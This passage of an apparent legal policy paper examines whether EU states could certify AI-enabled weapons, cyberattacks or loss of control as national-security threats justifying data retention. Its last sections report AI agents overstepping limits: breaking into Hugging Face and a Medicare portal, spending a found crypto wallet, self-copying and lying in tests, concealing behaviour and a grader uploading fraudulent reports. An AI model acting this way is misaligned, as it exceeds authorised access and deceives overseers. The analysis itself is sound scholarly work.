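Under paragraph 139, a court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions bind the government, must be able to review the order effectively. The reviewer has to verify that a threat of the required kind exists and that the state has respected the conditions and safeguards, so checking only that the minister followed the right procedure would not be enough. The Court of Justice normally requires approval before the authorities consult stored data, but paragraph 139 does not require it before a retention order takes effect, so a later challenge can probably suffice if it is effective.

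Under paragraph 138, an order may last only as long as strictly necessary. The government may renew it if the threat continues, but each order must have a foreseeable end, and retention "cannot be systematic in nature". The Court did not define "systematic" or limit the number of renewals.

Companies must keep records even after the order that required them expires. In France an order may last at most a year, but its expiry does not shorten the year for which companies must keep each record. According to the title of Denmark's 2025 order in the official database Retsinformation, phone companies had to record data until 29 March 2026 and must store them until 29 March 2027. A one-year order therefore requires companies to store some data until two years after it begins.

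### Review in France, Ireland and Denmark

| | France | Ireland | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders retention | The prime minister | A High Court judge, at the justice minister's request | The justice minister |
| Independent check beforehand | No | Yes, in private | No |
| Challenge afterwards | In the Conseil d'État | The section on these orders provides none | In the ordinary courts |
| Who argues against the government | Whoever sues | Nobody | Whoever sues |
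| Published reasons | One line, with more if the court rules | None | A detailed annex |

In France, opponents may ask the Conseil d'État to annul the decree and to issue an urgent ruling suspending it in the meantime. In its 2023 judgment on the previous year's decree, the Conseil d'État applied what French lawyers call "normal" review to the question of whether a serious threat exists. This means that the judge decides whether the government was right, as paragraph 139 requires. Under the weaker kind of review, a French judge intervenes only if the government has made an obvious mistake.

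However, the French procedure is slow. Two citizens brought their challenge on 20 October 2022, the day before the decree took effect, and the court ruled on 30 June 2023. By then the order had less than four months left, and companies had already stored eight months of records. A judge could have suspended the decree much sooner, but probably with much less evidence.

In Ireland, the check takes place before every order, whether or not anyone sues. Section 3A of the Irish Act, which the Law Reform Commission's *Communications (Retention of Data) Act 2011* (2025) reproduces with later amendments, requires the minister to assess the threat and the effect of retention on people's rights. The application for an order must include this assessment and state its grounds on oath. A judge designated by the President of the High Court at the minister's request then hears only the government's side.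 The judge may limit the order to certain kinds of data and attach conditions to it.

Under the section, however, the minister must be satisfied that the threat exists, while the judge need only be satisfied that the order is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A careful judge can still examine whether the threat exists, since an order against a nonexistent threat cannot be necessary. Another judge might leave that question to the minister, and the review would then fall short of paragraph 139. The public can't tell which reading the judges have adopted. Irish Legal News' report on the 2024 order, *Secret court hearing again approves surveillance for next 12 months*, doesn't name the judge.

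The Danish minister consults another minister but does not need a court's approval. In January 2022, while parliament was considering the present law, the left-wing MP Karina Lorentzen Dehnhardt asked about a stricter version. Each order would have lasted at most three months, and the government could have extended it only if a court found, in a closed hearing, that the threat test was still met. The justice minister, Nick Hækkerup, rejected the idea in Justitsministeriet's *L 93* (2022), a written answer to parliament. He considered orders of up to a year proportionate. He also argued that court approval would add nothing to the review already available under section 63 of the Danish constitution, especially as the ministry would publish its reasons with each order.

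### The Danish case in Strasbourg

Less than two months later, a ruling by Denmark's Supreme Court showed how narrow that review can be. The Association Against Illegal Surveillance had sued the justice minister in 2018 to have the previous retention order, from 2006, declared invalid for everyone. On 30 March 2022, the day the new law came into force, the judges found no basis for setting the order aside generally and regardless of the circumstances, as Højesteret's *No basis for finding the Logging Order to be invalid* (2022) reports. Danish courts may decline to apply a rule that breaches EU law, but only in a specific case.

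The association, Foreningen imod Ulovlig Logning, took its complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, not EU law. In its *Reply to Government's Observations*, the association argued that little had changed in 2022 except that the government now cited national security, and that the alleged threat was subject to "no effective review of any kind".

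The European Court of Human Rights never decided whether that was true. In *Association Against Illegal Surveillance v. Denmark* (2024), application 37050/22, it unanimously declared the case inadmissible because the association had not used the remedies available in Denmark. The association could have asked for a ruling on the retention of its own data or its members' data, or claimed compensation, even a symbolic sum, and the Danish courts would have had to decide. It had also not challenged the 2022 order in Denmark. The court sometimes examines surveillance laws in the abstract, but mainly where people cannot find out whether the state is watching them, and Danish phone users know that companies keep their records.

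According to Ritzau's *Court declines case on telecom data storage*, the association cannot appeal and has no money for another attempt after spending 3.2 million kroner (about €430,000). Ritzau also reports that the justice ministry itself had recognised a high risk that the 2022 law did not comply with EU law.

The Danish government can fairly say that an international court considered its remedies effective. But the Strasbourg judges did not examine whether Denmark faced a serious threat, and they had no reason to ask whether Danish review satisfies paragraph 139. It may not, because a claimant who won would stop the authorities from applying the order to her, but the companies could go on storing everyone else's records until the government changed the rules. The government replied in Strasbourg that it had changed the law after losing such cases in other fields. The Court of Justice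 has not ruled on whether the Danish, French or Irish procedure is good enough.

### Secret evidence

An order is hard to challenge without knowing why the government made it. The EU case law on this problem comes from decisions about individuals. *ZZ* (C-300/11, 2013) concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality whom the United Kingdom had refused, on security grounds, to readmit. The Court of Justice held that a state may restrict his right to a remedy only as far as strictly necessary, and must in any event tell him the essence of the grounds for the refusal.

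*Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes how the Court extended this rule to an asylum seeker in 2022 and to foreign relatives of EU citizens in 2024, while the Hungarian authorities treated each ruling as limited to its own field. In the asylum case, the Court also held that a judge's access to the secret file cannot make up for the applicant's inability to defend himself.

The most recent ruling concerned a man who had come to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer and had two children with his Hungarian partner. A security agency called him a threat without giving reasons, and the immigration authority, which had to follow the agency's opinion, ordered him to leave and banned him for ten years. The Hungarian courts had since begun to invite a public prosecutor to read the secret file in such cases, but the prosecutor could not tell the person what it contained. According to the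 Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-26/25* (2026), this procedure did not protect the man's rights. Under EU law, judges need not be able to give him access to classified files, but they must be able to draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose, and they must assess the decision only on the grounds and evidence they have received.

*ZZ* and *Bukla* are not about data retention, and they differ considerably from a retention case. Each man had to know the allegation against him to answer it, whereas a retention order contains no allegation against anyone. If the government had to give the essence of its grounds to anyone who sued, it would in practice be telling the whole public, including the people its security services are watching. It could add that the Conseil d'État accepted a single line in the 2022 decree as sufficient.

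Still, these rulings rest on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter, which also protects people who aren't accused of anything. A phone user can hardly argue that her country faces no serious threat if she doesn't know what the threat is supposed to be. A court that applied the rule to retention might require the government to disclose the kind of threat and the main reasons for taking it seriously, but let it keep names and sources secret. The Danish annexes show that a government can do this. The Irish notices would fail such a test because they don't even identify the kind of threat.

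Disclosure can also change what the authorities claim. Matevžič reports that after the 2022 ruling, Hungarian security agencies in several cases issued new opinions clearing the person instead of explaining the old ones. The original findings may have been weak, or the agencies may have cared more about protecting their sources. In other cases they disclosed a single sentence citing an article of the criminal code, which Matevžič does not regard as the essence of the grounds.

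Ireland could improve its hearings without publishing secrets by appointing a lawyer to argue against the minister. In *Bukla*, the prosecutor was no substitute for informing the man himself. That objection is weaker for a retention order, because the lawyer would speak for phone users in general and would not need any one person's account of the facts.

### Renewal and permanence

Denmark's first order under the present law ran until 29 March 2023, as its title in Retsinformation shows, and the second began the next day. The 2025 order likewise ended the day before the current one began. The current order (Justitsministeriet, 2026) says the rules lapse on 30 March 2028, but nothing prevents a minister from signing another order before then.

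The Conseil d'État rejected the 2022 French applicants' argument that this kind of repetition was unlawful. It held that neither EU nor French law requires a new order to be based on a threat that differs in nature or intensity from the previous one. It also noted that the government can end an order early if the conditions for it no longer hold.

In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who both work for digital-rights groups, call retention in France and Denmark "*de facto* permanent", although they think the Court of Justice arguably meant it to be exceptional. The Court adviser whose 2026 opinion they criticise has separately worried about the burden on companies that must keep several overlapping sets of data.

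Whether unbroken renewal is unlawful depends on what "systematic" means. It might mean automatic, in which case a fresh and honest assessment each year is enough. The wording gives this reading some support. In paragraph 142, on crime, the Court objected to states keeping data "systematically and continuously", which suggests that the two words differ in meaning, and paragraph 138 uses only the first. The Court also expressly allowed renewal for an ongoing threat, and such a threat provides no obvious point at which to interrupt renewal.

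But the Court had earlier insisted that the exception must not become the rule. If a country has kept everyone's records continuously for ten years, retention is the rule there, however many assessments the ministry has written. A judge who accepted this argument could still allow renewals, but examine each one more closely and expect better evidence for the eighth order than for the first.

When the Danish justice ministry was planning the law in 2021, it argued that retention would not become systematic because the terrorism assessment was flexible enough to change, and said that the threat had not always been "serious". But the assessments had put the threat at that level every year since the scale was introduced in 2014. The ministry acknowledged that earlier assessments had no levels and could not be compared with later ones, so it had no example of the official level changing.

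Critics can also cite Hækkerup's answer to parliament, in which he described the bill's purpose as keeping traffic data available for fighting crime, as far as EU law allowed. The bill also dealt with targeted retention against serious crime, so his answer does not prove that national security was a pretext. But it does suggest that a government may want an order to continue for reasons that have little to do with the threat it certifies.

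### How a judge could test evidence about AI

Judges have plenty of experience with terrorism, but few could say whether an experiment on an AI model was any good. They could still check it by asking how it was done, without repeating it. Suppose a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, and relies on a company's trial in which 14 of 20 untrained volunteers completed a laboratory procedure with a model's help. The judge can ask how many completed it without the model. If 12 out of another 20 did, the trial shows hardly any benefit from the model. She can also ask whether the second group had a search engine, whether the company had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face, and whether the procedure was a hard part of making the virus or an easy one. These questions would expose a poor trial, though an independent expert could suggest better ones.

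A forecast is harder to test because part of it concerns events that haven't happened. The judge can check the facts it starts from and consider separately the reasoning that leads to the prediction. She can look at the forecaster's earlier predictions, particularly those whose dates have passed, and ask why the ministry preferred this forecast to more reassuring ones. As in *Pfizer*, the antibiotics case, she could examine the authorities' reasons without settling the science herself.

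In its 2021 planning, the Danish ministry expected that courts could review only its own assessment, because the underlying intelligence was largely classified, but that senior officials could testify about how they had reached their conclusions. The people who test AI models could also testify about how they reached theirs. A tester who can explain under questioning why she chose a task and which results surprised her gives a judge more information than a ten-page summary does.

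Courts in the three countries would probably handle the evidence differently. The Conseil d'État asked for evidence on its own initiative in 2021 and could ask for a company's test records. A Danish civil court may consider only what the parties put before it, so an association with no money would have to find and pay its own scientists. In Ireland, the judge might hear an official's sworn summary of a company's report on its own product, with nobody there to ask about the volunteers who had no access to a model.

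Under paragraph 139, the reviewer can be an independent administrative body instead of a court. Its members could include biologists and computer scientists. The body would need the power to block the order, and it could not be the institute that supplied the government's evidence.

Companies may want to keep their test results secret because attackers would learn from them, which is a security reason of the kind accepted in *ZZ*. They may also want to keep the results from competitors, which is a much weaker reason for withholding evidence when everyone's privacy is at stake. In either case, the government can usually disclose the essence of the results without the details. For example, it could disclose that a model already on sale had guided beginners through most of the steps in making a dangerous virus, without naming the virus or the steps.

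If a company refused to let the judge see its results, and she applied *Bukla* by analogy, she would have to decide without them rather than take them on trust. She should be cautious even if she sees them, because a company may exaggerate its model's capabilities to impress investors or understate them to avoid regulation.

*Bukla* also suggests that a minister should not simply adopt someone else's conclusion. The Court objected to a system in which the immigration authority had to follow an agency's unexplained opinion and could not weigh the circumstances itself. A minister who certified a threat because the head of an AI laboratory had called it grave would have more freedom than that authority but would not have examined the evidence any better.

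### A temporary order for a lasting risk

Paragraph 138 limits how long each order can last, but not how long the threat can. A danger that lasts thirty years can therefore support thirty one-year orders in principle, provided concrete circumstances justify each one. It is harder to say whether each yearly renewal would be a real decision.

Yearly renewal arguably suits AI particularly well. Developers replace their models within months, so a year-old test may describe a product that hardly anyone still uses. A deadline obliges the government to gather new evidence, and its conclusion may change if, for instance, a developer has repaired a faulty safeguard. Even a year may be too long. The three-month orders that Dehnhardt proposed would fit AI better than they fit terrorism, where investigations often take years. The eight months that the French judges needed would be a serious problem,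 because the evidence before them might concern a model that its developer had already withdrawn.

Skeptics of renewal can reply that AI mostly changes in one direction. Models become more capable and published ones stay in circulation, so each year's review would find at least as much cause for concern as the last. Everyone would know the result before the ministry did the review. Denmark maintained its finding on terrorism even after charges fell steeply, and with AI a ministry might never have a falling number to explain.

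The passage of time would not reveal a mistake either. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, the chance of twenty years without one is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent. If there is no danger, it is 100 per cent. A judge could therefore learn very little from twenty quiet years about which estimate was right. Predictions of a higher risk are easier to check. If a ministry put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent in each of three years, then by its own estimate the chance of three years without one would be only one in eight.

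A court could expect every certification to state what would end the threat, such as the arrest of a particular group or the repair of a particular flaw. A government that relied only on the existence of capable AI could not name such an event. Paragraph 138 does not expressly require a government to name one, but a ban on systematic retention achieves very little if no realistic event would stop the renewals.

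## Could AI help with weapons and cyberattacks be certified as a threat?

AI help with weapons and cyberattacks is the easier kind of AI danger to certify because a person or a state still intends the harm. If a terrorist group uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, the group is the threat and the chatbot is its tool. This scenario therefore satisfies even the narrow reading of paragraph 135, which requires a hostile person.

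The government still has to show that AI adds to the threat. Danish analysts measure a terrorist threat by capacity, intention and planning, and AI mostly affects capacity. A laboratory test may establish that a model could help an untrained person make a poison, but evidence that anyone intends to do so has to come from the police or the intelligence services.

Denmark's 2026 order, published by Retsinformation, is a modest precedent for counting online help as part of a terrorist threat. Danish military intelligence wrote that far-right extremists on digital platforms could become willing and able to commit attacks in Europe, and the justice ministry included this in its own finding. But the same agency reported that terrorists in Europe typically use simple means, such as knives, and thought this probably explained why they had killed fewer people in 2024 and 2025. An official who fears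 AI-designed poisons has to explain why attackers who mostly ignore the more ambitious methods already available would take up new ones.

### What developers report about biological and chemical weapons

Much of the public evidence on weapons comes from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It publishes its test results for each new model in a "system card". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

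Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic decided in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

A ministry could easily overstate the significance of the lower threshold. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes it, and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier models as if they did. This is a good reason for a company to add safeguards, but legally it resembles the precautionary principle more than a finding that a threat is genuine.

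In tests, specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4, with 0 meaning it added nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.

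The same testers found serious mistakes, including guessed figures and quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users with enough expertise to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others tended to carry them forward. This matters for the threat test because amateurs, who would gain most from expert help, are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

Mythos 5.2 did somewhat better in a planning exercise that Mowshowitz quotes. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In each of the two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees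 that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but doubts that such exercises would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

A ministry would also have to consider which version of a model an attacker could use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The most striking evidence for a certification is Anthropic's statement in June that an earlier model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it has no safeguards. But an ordinary terrorist lacks such resources and would have to get round the safeguards to use the model without them.

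Safeguards can also change within the year that a certification covers. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much harmless work (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). They still blocked work that could also be used to make weapons. The change may have been reasonable, but a ministry that had based its finding on the old safeguards would have had to reassess it. The ministry would also need to test models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards from those models.

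### The trial with 153 novices

Expert ratings and written tests don't show whether a beginner can do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet only. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

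Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent, but that difference fell just short of significance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would manage a task with the internet alone, about 28 would manage it with AI on this estimate, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 15, which is fewer than without AI, to 52. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so some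 participants might have finished with more time.

A government could fairly object that the trial tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. It is much less clear that the newer models would help beginners more. They do better in Anthropic's tests, but the 2025 models also did well on written biology tests, and beginners still gained little from them in the laboratory. The state has to prove the threat, and showing that a negative result is out of date does not do that. The government would need a new trial, ideally one that also included people with some training, who can recognise a model's mistakes.

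The trial also gives a judge reason to be careful with users' own reports of how much AI helped them. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This casts some doubt on the statements of participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise, who said they could not have done the work alone. That exercise had no comparison group.

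### Whether anyone has tried to misuse AI for weapons

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes real attempts by users to get help with worrying research. *Anthropic report*, by the physician Gounder (2026), counts five biological cases. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude to Develop Biological Weapons* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in one case a foreign military laboratory was researching a mosquito-borne virus. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) probably describes the same case. In Ortutay's account, a user asked for help with a grant application for research to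 make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

These cases are concrete circumstances in that something happened, but they lack evidence of intention. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which reposts a *New York Times* article, reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose. Scientists who apply for grants are usually trying to publish their work, and military laboratories also develop vaccines. None of the reported details connects the cases to a plan against an EU country.

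An intelligence service may know more than has been made public. Anthropic did not publicly name the users, but it could identify them to the authorities. If the service recognised the military laboratory as part of a hostile state's weapons programme, a doubtful incident could become strong evidence. The case would then resemble Denmark's warning about quantum computers, which named a state and described what that state was probably already doing.

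Some people do want to use such weapons in Europe. In 2018 German police arrested an Islamist in Cologne who had produced the poison ricin at home, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. An official could cite the case as proof of intention, but a critic could reply that he made the ricin years before capable chatbots existed, so AI was not necessary.

### Whether AI-assisted cyberattacks fit an existing category

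Cyberattacks are easier to certify because governments already certify them. Denmark certifies "cyberattacks and cyber-espionage", and the French judges included foiled cyberattacks in their account of the threat in 2023. Neither category depends on the attacker's tools, so if a foreign intelligence service breaks into a ministry's network, it makes no legal difference whether an officer or an AI agent wrote the code.

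The attack must still be serious enough to threaten national security, so AI matters most to the legal analysis when hostile people already want to do serious damage but lack the skill. The pro-Russian hackers who have tried to manipulate Danish industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as waterworks, have shown that intent. Better tools could turn a group that mostly disrupts websites into a danger to the water supply. AI adds much less to the threat from a state that could already destroy such systems and has chosen not to.

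There is good evidence that attackers' capacity is growing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of their targets. According to Ortutay's summary of its September 2026 report, Anthropic believes that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can create threats that were impossible a year earlier.

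In its own tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as the previous models on every cyber test the company reported, but saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. However, many damaging intrusions exploit known weaknesses that nobody has repaired, so a model that finds and uses these quickly could help an attacker a great deal without inventing anything.

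The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what AI contributed to an attack. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). In November, Futurism reported on Binance's investigation, which described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. But the security executive Ori Segal, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argues that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the attackers benefited from a weakness in Binance's AI rather than from an AI of their own.

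A European ministry should therefore hesitate to cite the theft as an example of uplift. The theft would be better evidence of North Korea's skill and persistence. The ministry would also have to explain how robbing an exchange threatened its own country. A state's involvement makes the theft more than ordinary crime, and the proceeds might pay for weapons, but customers losing money is much less serious than the collapse of an economic structure.

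### How confident the security agencies are

European agencies say, with varying confidence, that AI helps attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), judged that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, which on the scale British agencies use means a probability of about 95 per cent or more. But it thought it unlikely that anyone would fully automate an advanced attack before 2027.

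The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was more cautious in its *Threat Landscape 2025*. It wrote that AI-supported phishing campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80 per cent of the social engineering observed worldwide by early 2025, a figure it took from others. Phishing emails can enable espionage, but most are used for ordinary fraud.

Europol, the EU's police agency, described organised crime in its 2025 threat assessment as destabilising society and as accelerated by AI. The word "destabilising" also appears in paragraph 135, but quoting Europol would not help a government much after *G.D.*, because organised crime does not qualify as a threat to national security through its gravity alone.

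None of these assessments is a finding about one country for the next 12 months, so a national agency would have to make that finding, as the Danish agencies do. The table compares the evidence for the two kinds of uplift with the main items Denmark and France relied on.

| Item | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people or states | Terrorists in general, and one foreign military laboratory whose purpose is unclear | Yes, including states that Denmark names |
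| Capacity | Some help for trained people, with no proven benefit for beginners | Yes, and growing |
| Intention | Not shown in the reported AI cases | Yes for espionage and disruption, less clearly for destruction |
| Recent incidents | Five suspicious cases that Anthropic disrupted | Yes, including intrusions with AI |
| Assessment by a security agency | Needed, since the AI evidence comes mostly from a company and academic researchers | Yes, though not always for one country |
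| Outlook for 12 months | Depends on test results and intelligence | Denmark already has one for cyberattacks in general |

### A certification in outline

Denmark's current order stops requiring companies to record new data after 29 March 2027. If the justice ministry wanted to include AI in the next order, it might give the following reasons. The sentence about an extremist group in point 4 is invented to show the kind of intelligence the ministry would need.

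1. In the 12 months from 30 March 2027, foreign states, hackers who support them and terrorists may use AI to attack Denmark. The threat of AI-assisted cyberattack is serious, genuine and present. The threat of an AI-assisted chemical or biological attack is serious, genuine and foreseeable.
2. Pro-Russian hackers regularly attack Danish websites and have sometimes tried to manipulate industrial control systems. Islamic State and al-Qaida still intend to attack targets in Denmark.
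3. AI models can now do much of the work of a cyberattack, which lets people with little training attempt attacks that used to need specialists. Our own experts have tested models available to the public and found that some of them would significantly help a person with a science degree to obtain a known weapon.
4. A state-sponsored group has used AI to break into organisations abroad. The police intelligence service has learned that an extremist group with members in Denmark has bought laboratory equipment and asked an AI system for help with a poison.
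5. Some evidence points the other way. Most terrorists still use simple weapons, developers block many dangerous requests, and a trial in 2025 found no significant benefit for beginners.
6. A successful attack could cut off water or electricity for weeks, or kill a large number of people. Either could seriously destabilise the country's social and economic structures.
7. The ministry will reconsider the finding on chemical and biological weapons if the police arrest the group, or if new tests show that the available models no longer provide significant help.

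Points 5 and 7 go beyond what governments have published. The Danish ministry left some contrary remarks out of its reasoning in 2026, and no order has listed what would end the threat. Including both points would make the document look less certain, but it would be much easier to defend because a judge could see that the ministry had considered the alternatives.

The tests in point 3 are also hypothetical. Denmark would need them because Anthropic's cautious classification does not establish that its models would help in this way. If the ministry removed the tests and the extremist group, the chemical and biological half would rely only on a general wish to attack Denmark and a disputed capacity, which would probably not amount to concrete circumstances. The cyber half would still hold, since it needs no secret intelligence beyond what the agencies have already reported.

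### How an opponent would attack it

A critic might first ask who is going to use AI in this way. Without the invented group, the ministry could not name anyone who would use it for weapons. It could reply that earlier certifications also relied on unidentified attackers, and that no court has required a government to match each terrorist with a weapon. But in those cases the agencies could show that similar people had recently carried out similar attacks. Knife attacks have happened many times, so a general intention to kill makes another one foreseeable, but it does little to make a biological attack foreseeable, with or without AI.

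The critic could then object that the evidence comes from Anthropic, which designs the tests, runs most of them and sells the product. According to Ortutay, the company was also planning to go public in the autumn of 2026. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 findings, encourages the company to develop new tests with third parties, enlarge its trials with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. A ministry could answer most of this criticism by having its own experts repeat the important tests, but not by quoting a system card alone.

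The most damaging objection is that AI adds nothing to the legal basis. Point 2 of the outline comes almost entirely from the 2026 order, which certified terrorism and cyberattack without mentioning AI. A judge could cross out every reference to AI and still uphold the new order, which would leave the ministry with no precedent for AI.

This does not make the reference to AI unlawful. A government may describe a threat accurately even if a shorter description would do, and the French judges upheld orders that rested on several threats of unequal strength. But it does mean that uplift would change the outcome only in unusual circumstances, such as a decline in the established threats. Suppose the Danish terrorism analysts lowered their rating by two levels, foreign espionage fell sharply, and hackers without state support became the main concern. Before AI, a judge might have classed these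 hackers as a threat only to public security. If AI had since enabled them to shut down hospitals across the country, the certification would depend on that change, and the ministry would have to prove it with evidence from real attacks or realistic tests.

The AI evidence would also matter if a government ordered cloud companies to keep detailed records of rented computing power. A finding that a hostile group is renting processors to run an AI system for hacking would give the government a reason for such an order, whereas a finding that terrorists carry knives gives it no obvious one. The government would therefore have to rely on the AI evidence, and the companies would have good reason to challenge it.

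On the public evidence of late 2026, a state such as Denmark could defend including AI-assisted cyberattacks in its certification, mainly because its certification already covers cyberattacks. The state could not yet certify AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons as a separate threat without intelligence about someone who intends to use them. A single well-documented plot could change that, even if AI models did not improve.

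## Could loss of control over AI be certified as a threat?

Loss of control over AI may involve no plot for the police to uncover, because it can happen without anyone intending harm. If the Court of Justice decides that a threat to national security requires a hostile human, no government will be able to certify this danger. The Court has not decided that, so the evidence is worth testing on the broader reading, under which running an AI system can threaten a country as running a nuclear reactor can.

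Danish terrorism analysts look for capacity, intention and planning. Capacity means much the same for an AI system as for a terrorist. In place of intention, a government could show that AI systems tend to do things their operators have not authorised. The older evidence for this comes from staged tests, including some by the research group Apollo Research in which several models tried to disable oversight or deceive their developers (Fortune, 2026). One copied what it believed were its own files to another server and then lied about it. But the researchers had strongly instructed the models to pursue a goal, and a judge might ask whether they would act similarly without such an instruction.

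### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is better because it includes events outside the laboratory. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, publishes cases in which its agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision) did things nobody had authorised. By 16 October it had listed 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

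One agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first refused its request. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task. Both agents expressed doubts in their written reasoning about whether this was ethical, but went ahead. In the latest case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports.

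In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible.

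Specialists disagree about what the break-in shows. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, told Fortune in July that he saw no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. A month later OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to conceal their behaviour during internal tests, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the event as a plain case of an AI going rogue. The agents were only trying to answer the question they had been set, but the blogger argues that such failures were always going to happen this way.

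The blogger's point is a good one for the purposes of national security law, because a reactor meltdown is dangerous whether or not anyone intends it. But motive still matters for predicting what an agent will do next. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task has no obvious reason to stay there afterwards, whereas an agent with a hidden aim might wait for a better opportunity. If the agents were only cheating at a test, the incident is weaker evidence of a lasting danger.

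### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email that nobody there noticed for a day and a half. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

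OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information "at this stage", according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). He nevertheless called the breach unacceptable, described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Hollingworth adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

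No one had chosen Australia as a target, and the developer was across the Pacific, so a European government cannot assume it is safe because AI companies are far away. The harm, however, was slight. A country can function normally after an outsider copies its unpublished health statistics, and as far as the reports describe it, the Australian response consisted of investigations and plans for legislation.

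### What is known about incidents in the EU

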